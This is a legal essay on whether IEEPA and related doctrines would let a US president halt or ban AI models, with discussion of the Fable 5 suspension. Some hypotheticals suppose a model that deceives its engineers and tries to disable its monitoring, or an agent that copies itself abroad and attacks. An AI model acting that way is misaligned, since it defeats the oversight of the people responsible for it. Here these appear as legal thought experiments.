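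On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reported that one objection to that draft was that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

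Trump answered that concern in section 3(c) of the order, where he wrote that nothing in the section should be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A developer fighting an IEEPA licensing order would certainly quote this, but Trump disclaimed only what section 3 might authorize. He did not concede that he lacked the power under other laws, and in section 5 he preserved whatever authority agencies already had. He cited no emergency statute, so the order contains no interpretation of IEEPA. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time.

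The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether officials claimed any legal authority for it. The White House accord of 29 September is no better as evidence, because it is also voluntary and no court could enforce it.

Critics across the political spectrum doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July, after OpenAI had held it back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order set up an involuntary preapproval system. These critics may be right about the pressure on companies, but informal pressure does little to establish a power under IEEPA, because a court has nothing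 to rule on when a company agrees to a request, and officials who only make requests have not claimed statutory authority to give orders.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the Commerce Department's order about foreign users. Officials and the company disagreed about whether a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, justified the order. Rozenshtein recounts the government's side from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbroken Fable could work as a cyberweapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

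Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic complied with the directive but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in a statute.

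Commerce invoked export law, not IEEPA. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited both a regulation on exports for foreign military intelligence and the 2018 act's provision on emerging technology. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company without public notice. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

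The legal theory was weak because a Fable user sends prompts and gets answers but never receives the model. Export rules treat giving a foreigner source code as an export. They don't apply the same treatment to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that access to a chatbot reveals even less than object code does. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the license requirement and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

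The essay also concludes that using IEEPA instead would have been "even shakier", for three reasons. IEEPA exempts informational materials. The 2019 supply-chain order might have supplied an existing emergency, but it was designed for imports from foreign adversaries. And Treasury's sanctions office has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The exemption is the most serious obstacle, because a president could get around the other two by declaring a new emergency and addressing his own order to the company.

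When Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The episode is modest evidence against a broad IEEPA power. Officials wanted to restrict an American model quickly and said they feared foreign intelligence services, which is the kind of threat IEEPA requires. They still chose export law and wrote an order about foreigners. But they had practical reasons to do so. The export bureau could act by letter without a declared emergency, and the Supreme Court had ruled against the president on IEEPA less than four months earlier. Officials might have avoided IEEPA for those reasons even if they thought it applied.

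### Does novelty matter when the technology is new?

The government's best reply to the whole historical argument is that earlier presidents had no dangerous AI training to halt. Trade deficits existed throughout IEEPA's history, whereas models powerful enough to worry a president have existed for only a few years. By the logic of *Bunte*, officials' failure to claim a power means nothing until they have a reason to use it. Congress also wrote IEEPA for emergencies it could not foresee. When President Obama used it in 2015 to freeze the assets of foreign hackers, nobody could sensibly have objected that earlier presidents had not done so.

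This reply applies to most of the 49 years, but not to the period since 2023, in which two administrations have dealt with advanced AI and neither has used IEEPA to restrain a domestic developer. Three years is a short record, and for much of that time neither president wanted to stop anyone, so a court should give it much less weight than the tariff record.

But the reply assumes that the power in question is specifically to stop AI training. A court could define it more generally, as a power to stop Americans from using their own property because of a danger at home. Presidents have had many chances to claim that power. In the 1990s, American companies were developing strong encryption, which the government feared would help foreign spies and criminals. For several years the government relied on IEEPA to control exports of encryption software, but Americans remained free to use the software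 within the United States. In 2008, foreign banks and governments held large amounts of American mortgage debt, so the broad reading of "any interest" would have given President Bush enormous power over the mortgage market, but he asked Congress for a rescue law.

Encryption is a better example than the mortgage crisis, which began in the United States and so might have fallen outside IEEPA's foreign-origin condition anyway. Encryption was software made by Americans, and the government's fears were partly about foreigners, so the San Francisco company is in a similar position. The government can answer that there was no danger of encryption software acting on its own, and that a president facing a model that could do so might have gone further. That may well be true, but it bears on how badly a president would need the power rather than on whether IEEPA grants it.

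Obama's 2015 order was new only in its technology, because freezing foreigners' assets is what IEEPA has always been for. The foreign-model ban would also be new only in its technology, and the Kaspersky ban is a reasonably close precedent for it. The training-halt order and the deployment ban would apply IEEPA to both a new technology and a new kind of target. The technology's recent arrival explains why IEEPA hasn't been applied to it before, but not why IEEPA hasn't been applied to that kind of target.

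## Does an emergency or a national security purpose exempt an AI order from the doctrine?

In the tariff case, the government asked the Supreme Court for two exceptions to the major questions doctrine, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. A president who used IEEPA to stop an AI model would ask for both. The statute requires him to declare an emergency, and he would almost certainly say national security was at stake.

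Neither exception would change IEEPA's text. The president would no longer need especially clear wording from Congress, but his order would still have to involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. Kavanaugh, who supports the foreign affairs exception, wrote that Congress can draft foreign affairs statutes narrowly and that the Court has enforced the limits in such statutes.

### Emergencies

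Congress cannot predict emergencies, so it writes emergency statutes in broad terms and leaves the details to the president. The government argued that a judge who insists on specific wording defeats the purpose of such a law. This argument would be more persuasive about AI than it was about tariffs. Congress knew about trade deficits in 1977, but it could hardly have listed a program that copies itself onto other computers among the dangers a president might face. Congress might also need months to pass a law about a model that could escape within days.

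Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*. The student loan statute in that case also applied during national emergencies, and the Biden administration had said that the statute's "whole point" was to allow for unforeseen events.

Roberts also drew on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the supply of weapons. The Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. In a concurrence that judges now cite more often than the majority opinion, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Roberts applied the warning to IEEPA, under which dozens of declared emergencies remain in effect. He reasoned that if Congress has reason to fear that a president will declare an emergency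 to gain power, judges should expect Congress to speak clearly before it grants a power without limits.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this answer, so it does not bind lower courts. *Nebraska* does bind them, and its majority included the three tariff dissenters. The government could say that *Nebraska* concerned domestic loans, whereas IEEPA concerns foreign threats, but that is an argument for the foreign affairs exception. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh treated IEEPA's emergency purpose as one reason to think its broad wording was clear enough, and he did not defend a separate exception for emergencies.

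As an older example of the same problem, Gorsuch cited an 1841 English case in which the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owners' credit to keep it running. The court held that he needed the owners' express authority, even in a sudden emergency. A president facing a dangerous AI system would object that consulting Congress is harder than writing to the owners of a mine. Gorsuch accepted that legislating is slow and that a pressing problem makes it tempting to bypass Congress, but he considered the slowness part of the Constitution's design.

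The government might do better with the justices who reject the doctrine. In their dissents on vaccines and student debt, Kagan and Sotomayor gave weight to the scale of the crisis, so they might read IEEPA more broadly if a model were spreading from computer to computer. But the tariffs also rested on declared emergencies, and neither justice thought those emergencies made up for a power missing from the text.

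An exception for emergencies would also be hard to limit in AI policy. The danger from powerful models would last as long as anyone could train them, so a president could keep renewing the emergency and never have to show that Congress had clearly given him the power.

### Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception

The foreign affairs exception has more support. Kavanaugh devoted about a dozen pages of the principal dissent to it and wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that neither of the doctrine's two justifications works well in that field.

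Kavanaugh answered the concern about protecting Congress's lawmaking power by citing *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and a company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia argued that the law delegated too much power. The Court upheld the law and said that Congress must often allow the president more freedom abroad than it could allow him at home. Robert Jackson noted the same difference between "internal and external affairs" in a footnote to his *Youngstown* concurrence. Kavanaugh reasoned that if Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs, judges have less need of a doctrine that discourages delegation.

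Kavanaugh's practical justification is that in foreign affairs, Congress often uses vague language for enormous decisions on purpose, because it wants the president to be able to adapt. He made this argument earlier in a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone and internet subsidies, where he wrote that the doctrine "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent" in national security or foreign policy. He is also less worried than Gorsuch that Congress will permanently lose a power, since either chamber can refuse to fund what the president is doing until he accepts limits.

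He then gave two examples of the Court upholding major presidential actions without demanding explicit authority. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the military was holding an American citizen in the United States because he had taken up arms with the Taliban. After the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, without mentioning detention. Justice O'Connor's principal opinion still found that Congress had clearly authorized the detention, because armies at war have always detained enemy fighters.

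The other example was *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, which concerned President Reagan's suspension of Americans' lawsuits against Iran. The Court upheld his order without finding specific authority for it in IEEPA or in an older law on hostages. It relied instead on the "general tenor" of the legislation and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. Kavanaugh pointed out that in the workplace safety case, a domestic case decided only a year earlier, four justices had demanded a "clear mandate."

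*Hamdi* would be a more useful precedent than *Dames & Moore* for a president defending an AI order, because it involved an American citizen on American soil. The binding part of the tariff opinion leaves little room to extend *Dames & Moore*, even though that case looks closer because it concerned IEEPA itself.

### Does the exception depend on the statute or the order?

Kavanaugh wrote that IEEPA relates "directly and expressly" to foreign affairs, borrowing the phrase from a law review article. If that is enough for an exemption, every order under IEEPA is exempt, including one against a training run in Texas. But he also argued that tariffs are instruments of foreign policy, because they apply only to foreign goods and presidents use them as leverage in negotiations. Trump had imposed extra tariffs on India because it was importing Russian oil, then reduced them in February 2026 after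 India, according to the government, promised to stop. Kavanaugh would not have needed to make this argument about tariffs if every order under IEEPA were exempt.

Kavanaugh's exception more likely requires an order with a real foreign policy purpose, though the order may also affect Americans heavily. He accepted that wars, trade deals and tariffs all have large domestic effects, and he did not think those effects made the doctrine apply.

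A danger inside the country probably does not exempt an order from the doctrine just because it is grave. The government could also rely on the phrase "national security," since a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons threatens national security even if Americans built it and only Americans use it. Kavanaugh sometimes wrote of national security and foreign policy together, as though either were enough. But *Curtiss-Wright* was about relations with other countries, and both of his main examples involved a foreign enemy or a foreign government. He has also joined major questions decisions about COVID-19, even though it killed more Americans than most wars.

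*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review note, opposes applying the exception to security measures that restructure the domestic economy. Judges traditionally deferred to presidents in foreign crises because these called for expertise, speed and secrecy. Before the 2010s, presidents generally used IEEPA in such crises, as when George H. W. Bush placed an embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. According to the note, recent administrations have told the public that their economic measures help American industry, while describing them to the courts as foreign affairs.

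A president could do the same with AI by promising voters that an order would protect their jobs while his lawyers defended it in court as a response to Chinese spying. The note's criticism has less force when the order targets real spying, which does call for speed and secrecy. It applies much better to a licensing system that controlled who in the whole industry may build AI in America and on what terms.

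### Gorsuch's alternative

Gorsuch would ask whose constitutional power the president is using. When a president acts only on his own authority, as he does when he recognizes a foreign government, the doctrine does not apply because Congress has delegated nothing. When a statute overlaps with one of the president's own powers, he thinks the doctrine may apply with less force. But when the president has only the power Congress gave him, the doctrine applies in full, even if the subject concerns foreign countries.

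The tariffs were an easy case under this test because the government conceded that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* points out that Kavanaugh likewise argued from IEEPA and did not claim that control of foreign affairs lets a president impose tariffs without a statute.

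Gorsuch explained Kavanaugh's three precedents in the same way:

- In *Hamdi*, Congress had authorized military force, which brought in the president's own power as commander in chief.
- In *Dames & Moore*, the Court relied partly on the president's independent power to make agreements that settle claims with foreign governments.
- In *Curtiss-Wright*, the statute itself was narrow. It covered weapons and two countries, and Roosevelt first had to consult other governments and find that a ban might help restore peace.

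He also thought Kavanaugh's exception had no clear boundary. The dissenters in the power plant case had warned that climate change could cause mass migration and the collapse of foreign states, so he asked, "Was *West Virginia* a 'foreign affairs' case?" The same question applies to AI, because a model that escaped from a data center in Texas could cause harm in every country with an internet connection. If worldwide consequences were enough to trigger the exception, almost any AI order would be exempt.

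Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's test would be "jurisprudentially chaotic". Lawyers have argued since the founding about which powers belong to the president alone, and Robert Jackson complained in *Youngstown* that people used words such as "inherent" and "independent" without settled meanings. Del Terzo thinks Kavanaugh's criticism has some force, since a court could spend most of a case deciding whether the president has a power of his own before it reached the statute.

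Both justices relied on the same paper. In *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024), Bradley and Goldsmith rejected a general foreign affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine, but argued that courts should apply the doctrine less strictly where a statute relates to an independent presidential power. Gorsuch adopted essentially this position for major questions. He also quoted their conclusion that IEEPA does not "obviously connect to independent presidential power" in a way that would justify the looser treatment.

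Kavanaugh quoted the next step in Bradley and Goldsmith's argument, from the same part of their article. Presidents have used IEEPA and its predecessor in many important contexts for about a century, and Bradley and Goldsmith thought this practice was a reason to expect Congress to delegate broadly. They therefore thought the major questions doctrine threatened foreign affairs statutes less than other scholars had feared.

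Bradley and Goldsmith's argument from practice would not help a president much against a domestic AI developer. They wrote that a long history of a kind of action can show that Congress approved of it, and that the demand for clear authorization does not apply "to the extent that this is so in particular instances". Presidents have a long history of freezing foreign assets under IEEPA, but not of stopping American companies from using their own computers. On their reasoning, past practice could exempt the foreign-model ban from the doctrine, but the training-halt order would have neither past practice nor an obvious presidential power behind it.

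### What Roberts left open

Roberts refused to apply the foreign affairs exception to tariffs, but he did not fully endorse Gorsuch's test. He agreed that the president has some independent powers in foreign affairs and that Congress may intend to give him flexibility there. But he wrote that "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs", Congress would not give up its tariff power in vague language. A government lawyer defending an AI order would quote that clause, because an order that raises no revenue uses one of the "other powers".

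The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply to Foreign Affairs?* (2026) said that Roberts and Gorsuch had not fully addressed the issues Thomas and Kavanaugh raised. This seems right, at least about Roberts, who explained why tariffs are special but not what should happen when a president prohibits a transaction instead of taxing it.

In a comment reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Prof. Jack Goldsmith (Harvard) on the Tariff Decision* (2026), Goldsmith thought it very significant that three conservative justices had applied the doctrine in "the most difficult possible context". An AI developer could argue that if the doctrine covers tariffs on foreign goods, it must also cover a ban on American software. But tariffs were an easy context in one respect, because nobody claimed that the president shared the power to impose them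 with Congress. Kavanaugh called the doctrine's role in foreign affairs "at least an open question", and a lower court could reasonably agree, since neither view won five votes.

### Four possible dangers

The two tests would often lead to the same result for an AI order. They differ most when a foreign government is responsible for the danger but the order applies to an American company.

Suppose Chinese intelligence officers are copying the San Francisco company's weights. If the president freezes the assets of a Chinese firm that received them, that is an ordinary use of IEEPA, and the major questions doctrine should not block it under either test. If he instead orders the company to halt its training run until it has secured its network, Kavanaugh would probably still treat the order as a matter of foreign affairs, because its purpose is to keep a dangerous technology from a rival state.

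Gorsuch would ask whether the order overlaps with one of the president's own constitutional powers, and the answer would depend partly on the company's work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court traced the president's control over access to military secrets partly to his role as commander in chief. If the company were training the model on classified data for the Pentagon, an order to protect that data would overlap with that power. A model for ordinary customers holds no government secrets, so an order to stop it would not have the same overlap. Del Terzo makes a similar distinction for export controls, where he finds a plausible link to the president's military role for chips used in weapons but a much weaker one for civilian AI.

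Kavanaugh would exempt the foreign-model ban, since it restricts Americans' dealings with a Shanghai company. Gorsuch probably would not, because regulating foreign commerce is Congress's job and the president has no general power of his own to stop Americans buying foreign software. But the exemption would hardly matter, because the models are foreign-owned and the government could show the clear authority the doctrine requires. The president would need IEEPA only to restrict private users. He could order the armed forces not to use the company's models without invoking an emergency statute.

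A president could most plausibly rely on the commander-in-chief power when an AI agent attacks American systems from abroad. Suppose a foreign military is using an agent on servers in its own country to shut down American hospitals. Presidents have long claimed authority to repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, and the Court recognized a duty to do so in the *Prize Cases* during the Civil War. The president could order the military to disable the foreign servers without using IEEPA. If the attackers were also sending commands through the San Francisco company's model, the president could order the company to cut them off. Even Gorsuch might apply the doctrine lightly to that order because it would help repel the attack.

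That reasoning would support an order only while the attack lasted, not a ban on the model for every American customer six months later because someone might attack again. It would also be much weaker if no foreigner directed the agent. If an American company's agent copied itself onto a rented server in Finland and attacked from there, the attack would be foreign only in its location, and Kavanaugh might well regard the agent's escape as a domestic accident.

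**A domestic run that is dangerous in itself.** Suppose no foreigner is involved. The company's engineers find that the half-trained model deceives them and tries to disable its monitoring software, and the president orders them to stop the run. Gorsuch would apply the doctrine in full, because only Congress has power over the company's use of its own computers. Kavanaugh could exempt the order only if invoking a foreign affairs statute is enough by itself, and his treatment of the tariffs suggests that it is not.

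The president might argue that, as commander in chief, he must protect the country from the model. Truman made a similar claim about steel, and his case was stronger because American soldiers were fighting in Korea with weapons made from it. Justice Robert Jackson answered that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, not of the country's industries and inhabitants.

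The government could point out that Truman did not rely on a statute, whereas this president would have IEEPA. Under Jackson's concurrence, that difference would matter only if IEEPA covers the order. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. If IEEPA authorizes the training halt, the president's power is at its greatest. If it does not, his power is at best uncertain, and the company would argue that it is at its weakest because the drafters of IEEPA deliberately left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions.

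## Could the grant of power itself be unconstitutional?

Even if a court decides that IEEPA authorizes the training-halt order, the San Francisco company could still argue that, under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress had no right to give the president that authority, however clearly it wrote the statute. Judges would be wary of accepting this argument, because many of the sanctions now in force depend on the same sentence of IEEPA. A court would be much more likely to use the doctrine to read that sentence narrowly than to strike it down.

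### The intelligible principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives "All legislative Powers" to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not transfer those powers to another branch. But the executive always has to use some judgment about what laws require in order to carry them out. In 1928 the Court upheld a law that told the president to adjust tariffs until they equalized American and foreign production costs, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges still use that test. They look for a general policy that the executive must pursue and for limits clear enough that a court could tell if the executive had exceeded them.

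The Court has upheld nearly every statute challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, including laws that told agencies to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". It has struck down only two, both in 1935. A Harvard Law Review article, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

The article discusses *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that disappointed lawyers who wanted a stricter test. Four justices had shown interest in such a test in 2019. The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission adjusts every quarter. In early 2022 the rate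 was 25.2 percent of their projected revenue. Congress had set no maximum and required only that the payments be "sufficient".

The challengers argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress had to cap them. They also challenged the intelligible principle test itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. They lost 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the request if he ordered 500 pizzas. She added that a numerical cap could be ineffective, since a law allowing the commission to collect up to $5 trillion would include a cap too high to constrain it.

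IEEPA does not specify how long a president may halt a training run, or how large a run must be before he may halt it. After *Consumers' Research*, the company cannot win just by pointing out that those numbers are missing. It would do better to quote Kagan's opinion in that case, which repeats a remark from *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the air quality case, that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when the agency settles a technical detail, such as the definition of a country grain elevator. A power to decide which AI systems Americans may build is much closer to the first kind. But the Court has never explained how much more guidance is enough, and it upheld the air quality law even though that law affected the whole economy.

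A president could not answer the objection by supplying the guidance himself, such as by writing careful safety criteria into his order. The Court held in *Whitman* that an agency cannot cure an unconstitutional delegation by adopting its own limits, because the delegation's validity depends on what Congress wrote.

The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* describes the doctrine after *Consumers' Research* as "quiescent for now". That seems right about striking down statutes, but the doctrine has been more useful to judges interpreting them.

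### The doctrine in the tariff cases

In May 2025, a month before *Consumers' Research*, the trade court's three judges used the nondelegation and major questions doctrines as aids to interpretation. They reasoned that an unlimited power to set tariffs would be an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power, so they read IEEPA as granting a narrower power. They held that the worldwide tariffs exceeded that power, but they did not strike down the statute.

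The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed on statutory grounds, and no Supreme Court justice relied on the nondelegation doctrine to reject the tariffs. No higher court has therefore approved or rejected the trade court's constitutional reasoning. A judge in an AI case could adopt that reasoning but would not have to.

Kavanaugh discussed the nondelegation doctrine in his dissent because the challengers had raised it briefly. He thought IEEPA's limits were enough, citing its conditions for declaring an emergency, the default one-year limit on emergencies, the list of exceptions and the president's duty to report to Congress. He also warned that if the delegation of tariff power were unconstitutional, most of IEEPA's other powers would be too, including asset freezes and embargoes. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that the dissent's nondelegation problems were "just as acute"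 as its major questions problems, even under the lax modern test.

Appeals courts had already relied on limits like these when people accused of breaking sanctions challenged IEEPA. The defendants also argued, as an AI company could, that a president who issues an IEEPA order is deciding what people can go to prison for, because willfully violating the order is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a drug case, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress must give more guidance when it delegates that kind of power.

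The appeals courts concluded that IEEPA would pass even a stricter test. The Fourth Circuit upheld the statute in *United States v. Arch Trading Co.* (1993), a case about a Virginia company's deal to supply laboratory equipment to Iraq. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Dhafir* (2006), which concerned money a New York charity had sent to Iraq. The Third Circuit did too in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which involved a chemical engineer who had done business with Iran. These courts cited IEEPA's requirements that the President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and consult and report to Congress, as well as the statute's exceptions.

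These rulings make it very hard to persuade a trial judge in those circuits that IEEPA is void. They are less helpful to a president who wants to stop a training run in Texas. Each defendant had dealt with a country under American sanctions, so the statute's foreign limits clearly had some effect. No judge had to consider how much those limits would restrain a president if a 3 percent foreign shareholding were enough to satisfy one of them.

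### Thomas on privileges and rights

Thomas voted to uphold the tariffs and wrote separately to explain why the nondelegation doctrine did not bar them. His reasoning would help a president who banned a Chinese model, but it might also lead him to object to the training-halt order.

Thomas argues that the doctrine protects only "core legislative power", which he defines as the power to make rules that set the conditions on which people can lose life, liberty or property. He finds this limit in Article I and in the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which he traces to Magna Carta's promise that no free man would lose his rights except by "the law of the land". A rule that the king made alone was not the law of the land. Thomas gives the example of an English case of 1611, in which Chief Justice Coke held that the king could not prohibit new buildings in London by proclamation, because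 he could not create an offense without Parliament.

Many of Congress's powers fall outside this core, including the powers to raise armies, grant copyrights and regulate foreign commerce. British kings had held or claimed many of them, and Thomas thinks Congress may give them to the president in broad terms. In 1794, for example, Congress let President Washington stop ships from leaving American ports when Congress was not in session and he thought public safety required it.

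In Thomas's account, due process does not protect importing either, because nobody at the founding had a right to bring in foreign goods. Importing was a privilege, and the government may charge for a privilege, as it does when people mail a letter or enter a public park.

The San Francisco company owns its chips and is using them in its own building, so it is not asking for a privilege of this kind. To define life, liberty and property, Thomas cites a chapter of William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), which describes property as the "free use, enjoyment, and disposal" of what a person has acquired. Only the law of the land could restrict it. A presidential order to stop using the chips, with prison for anyone who willfully disobeys, looks much like the king's proclamation about buildings. The president could more easily restrict the company's next shipment of chips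 from Taiwan, because importing them would still be a privilege.

The deployment ban fits Thomas's theory at least as well. He lists regulating commerce among the states as a power Congress cannot delegate, and gives the example of rules against shipping drugs across state lines. A company that sells customers in Ohio access to a model in Texas is also engaged in commerce among the states.

Thomas adds that Congress cannot delegate these powers even if it does so unambiguously. His theory would therefore threaten some new AI laws as well as an aggressive use of IEEPA. If Congress let the president halt any domestic model he considered dangerous, Thomas might object even if the law explicitly mentioned AI. He would have less reason to object if Congress itself prohibited training under stated conditions and left the president to decide whether those conditions were met.

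### Does the inference hold up?

Thomas did not discuss domestic orders under IEEPA, but parts of his dissent would help the government. The 1794 embargo law covered American ships, so it let the president stop Americans from using their own property. The First Congress let the president write rules for merchants who traded with Indian tribes and set a $1,000 penalty for breaking them. Thomas approves of both laws, so he evidently does not think that American ownership and a legal penalty are enough to bar Congress from delegating a power.

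Thomas's test is whether the power concerns external affairs, and he classes trade with the tribes and with foreign countries as external. The government would argue that keeping advanced AI away from Chinese spies is external too. But Thomas separates external from internal affairs by the law that governs them. External affairs involve relations between sovereign nations, while a single country's domestic law governs internal affairs. Unlike an embargoed ship, which was part of the country's trade with other nations, a training run in Texas takes place entirely within the state, even if a foreign government would like to steal the result.

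Thomas also concluded that IEEPA's delegation was constitutional, and he joined Kavanaugh's statement that the statute constrains the president enough. He reasoned in part that Congress had limited the delegation to foreign commerce, citing the provision that contains the foreign-interest requirement. A president who stretched that requirement to cover an American company's computers would remove the limit Thomas relied on. Thomas could then hold, consistent with his earlier opinion, that IEEPA does not authorize the order.

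Gorsuch attacked the theory at length, but mostly with arguments that do not help the government. He pointed out that Article I lists Congress's powers without separating core powers from others, and that James Madison and Alexander Hamilton described them all as legislative. In the 1790s the House refused to let the president choose postal routes, although his choices would hardly have affected anyone's life, liberty or property. Gorsuch also doubted that the colonists who threw tea into Boston Harbor regarded import duties as a royal prerogative.

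All these arguments concern powers that Thomas would let Congress give away. Gorsuch does not dispute that Congress must keep its power over interstate commerce, which he lists among the few powers that Thomas's theory still protects. If Gorsuch is right, the doctrine applies to both tariffs and the training-halt order.

Another of his criticisms does make Thomas's vote harder to predict. Thomas joined the majority in the student loan case. Canceling a debt gives people a benefit and takes no one's property, so on Thomas's present theory Congress could presumably have delegated that power completely. So he has not always voted as the theory might suggest, although he has said since at least 2015 that Congress cannot delegate the power to make binding rules about private conduct. No other justice joined his dissent, and the Court's precedents do not draw his distinction, so a lower court could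 not rely on it to decide an AI case.

### Panama Refining and the oil ban

The two grants of power that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 both gave the president authority over American business, and one let him prohibit a type of trade. During the Depression, Texas and other states set quotas to keep producers from flooding the market with oil, but some producers ignored them. In the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, Congress let the president ban interstate and foreign shipments of oil produced above a state's quota. President Roosevelt imposed the ban that July. Violators faced a fine or up to six months in prison.

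In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court voted eight to one to strike down a provision that let the president ban certain oil shipments. Congress had not said what the president had to find before banning them. As the Court later summarized, the law provided no policy or criterion for deciding whether, when or how to act. In dissent, Justice Cardozo thought the act's general aims gave enough guidance because the president could prohibit only one kind of conduct in one industry.

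Gorsuch cited the case against Thomas because the Court struck down the power over foreign shipments along with the power over domestic ones. For an AI developer, the case shows that a ban can be an exercise of legislative power and that a statute with no standard can be unconstitutional even if its subject is narrow. The table compares the oil provision with the two readings of IEEPA's phrase "any interest".

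| | Oil provision (1933) | IEEPA, narrow reading | IEEPA, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the president may prohibit | Shipping oil produced above a state quota | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has a direct interest | Dealings in the property of almost any large company |
| What he must find first | Nothing | An unusual and extraordinary threat, in substantial part from abroad | The same |
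| Purpose of the ban | None stated for this power | Dealing with that threat | The same |

IEEPA would probably survive a direct comparison with *Panama Refining*, because even on the broad reading it has the standard that the oil provision lacked. "Deal with" an extraordinary foreign threat is at least as specific as "public interest", which the Court has accepted. The government could add that the Court in *Panama Refining* distinguished delegations involving foreign relations, in a passage that Kavanaugh cites.

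The comparison is less favorable to the government under the broad reading. That reading would give the president control over far more than one product in one industry, which makes the Court's remark about the entire national economy relevant. The standard also works only if somebody can enforce it. If a judge accepted the government's claims that courts cannot review an emergency declaration and that foreign-made chips make a threat foreign, the president could meet the main conditions largely by asserting that he had met them. A court would then have trouble telling whether he had stayed within the law, and the intelligible principle test requires that a court be able to tell.

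A permanent licensing system would bring the case closer to the other 1935 decision, *Schechter Poultry*. The same 1933 act let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, guided by little more than the general aim of reviving the economy. IEEPA contains no guidance on how to license AI developers. In broadcasting, the Court found the missing detail in the rest of the statute, which was all about broadcasting. The rest of IEEPA is about foreign property and emergencies, so a regulator of domestic AI would find very little help there.

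### Would a court void IEEPA or narrow it?

Kagan wrote in *Consumers' Research* that judges should read statutes to comply with the Constitution if they can. She cited, among other cases, a 1980 decision about a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical linked to leukemia. Four justices thought the government's reading of the statute might be unconstitutional under the 1935 decisions, so they preferred a reading that required officials to find a significant risk before setting a limit. The Court rejected the benzene limit but left the statute in place, and only Justice Rehnquist would have struck down the provision.

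The Court has used a similar method in foreign affairs. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused the artist Rockwell Kent a passport because of his alleged Communist ties. The passport law was worded broadly enough to permit the refusal, but the Court read it narrowly because a citizen's freedom to travel was at stake. That let the Court avoid the constitutional question. An AI developer could argue that courts should also read a law on foreign property narrowly when a president uses it against Americans at home.

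Applied to IEEPA, this method would favor the narrow reading of "any interest". The order to halt training would fail because of the statute's wording, but ordinary sanctions and the foreign-model ban would survive.

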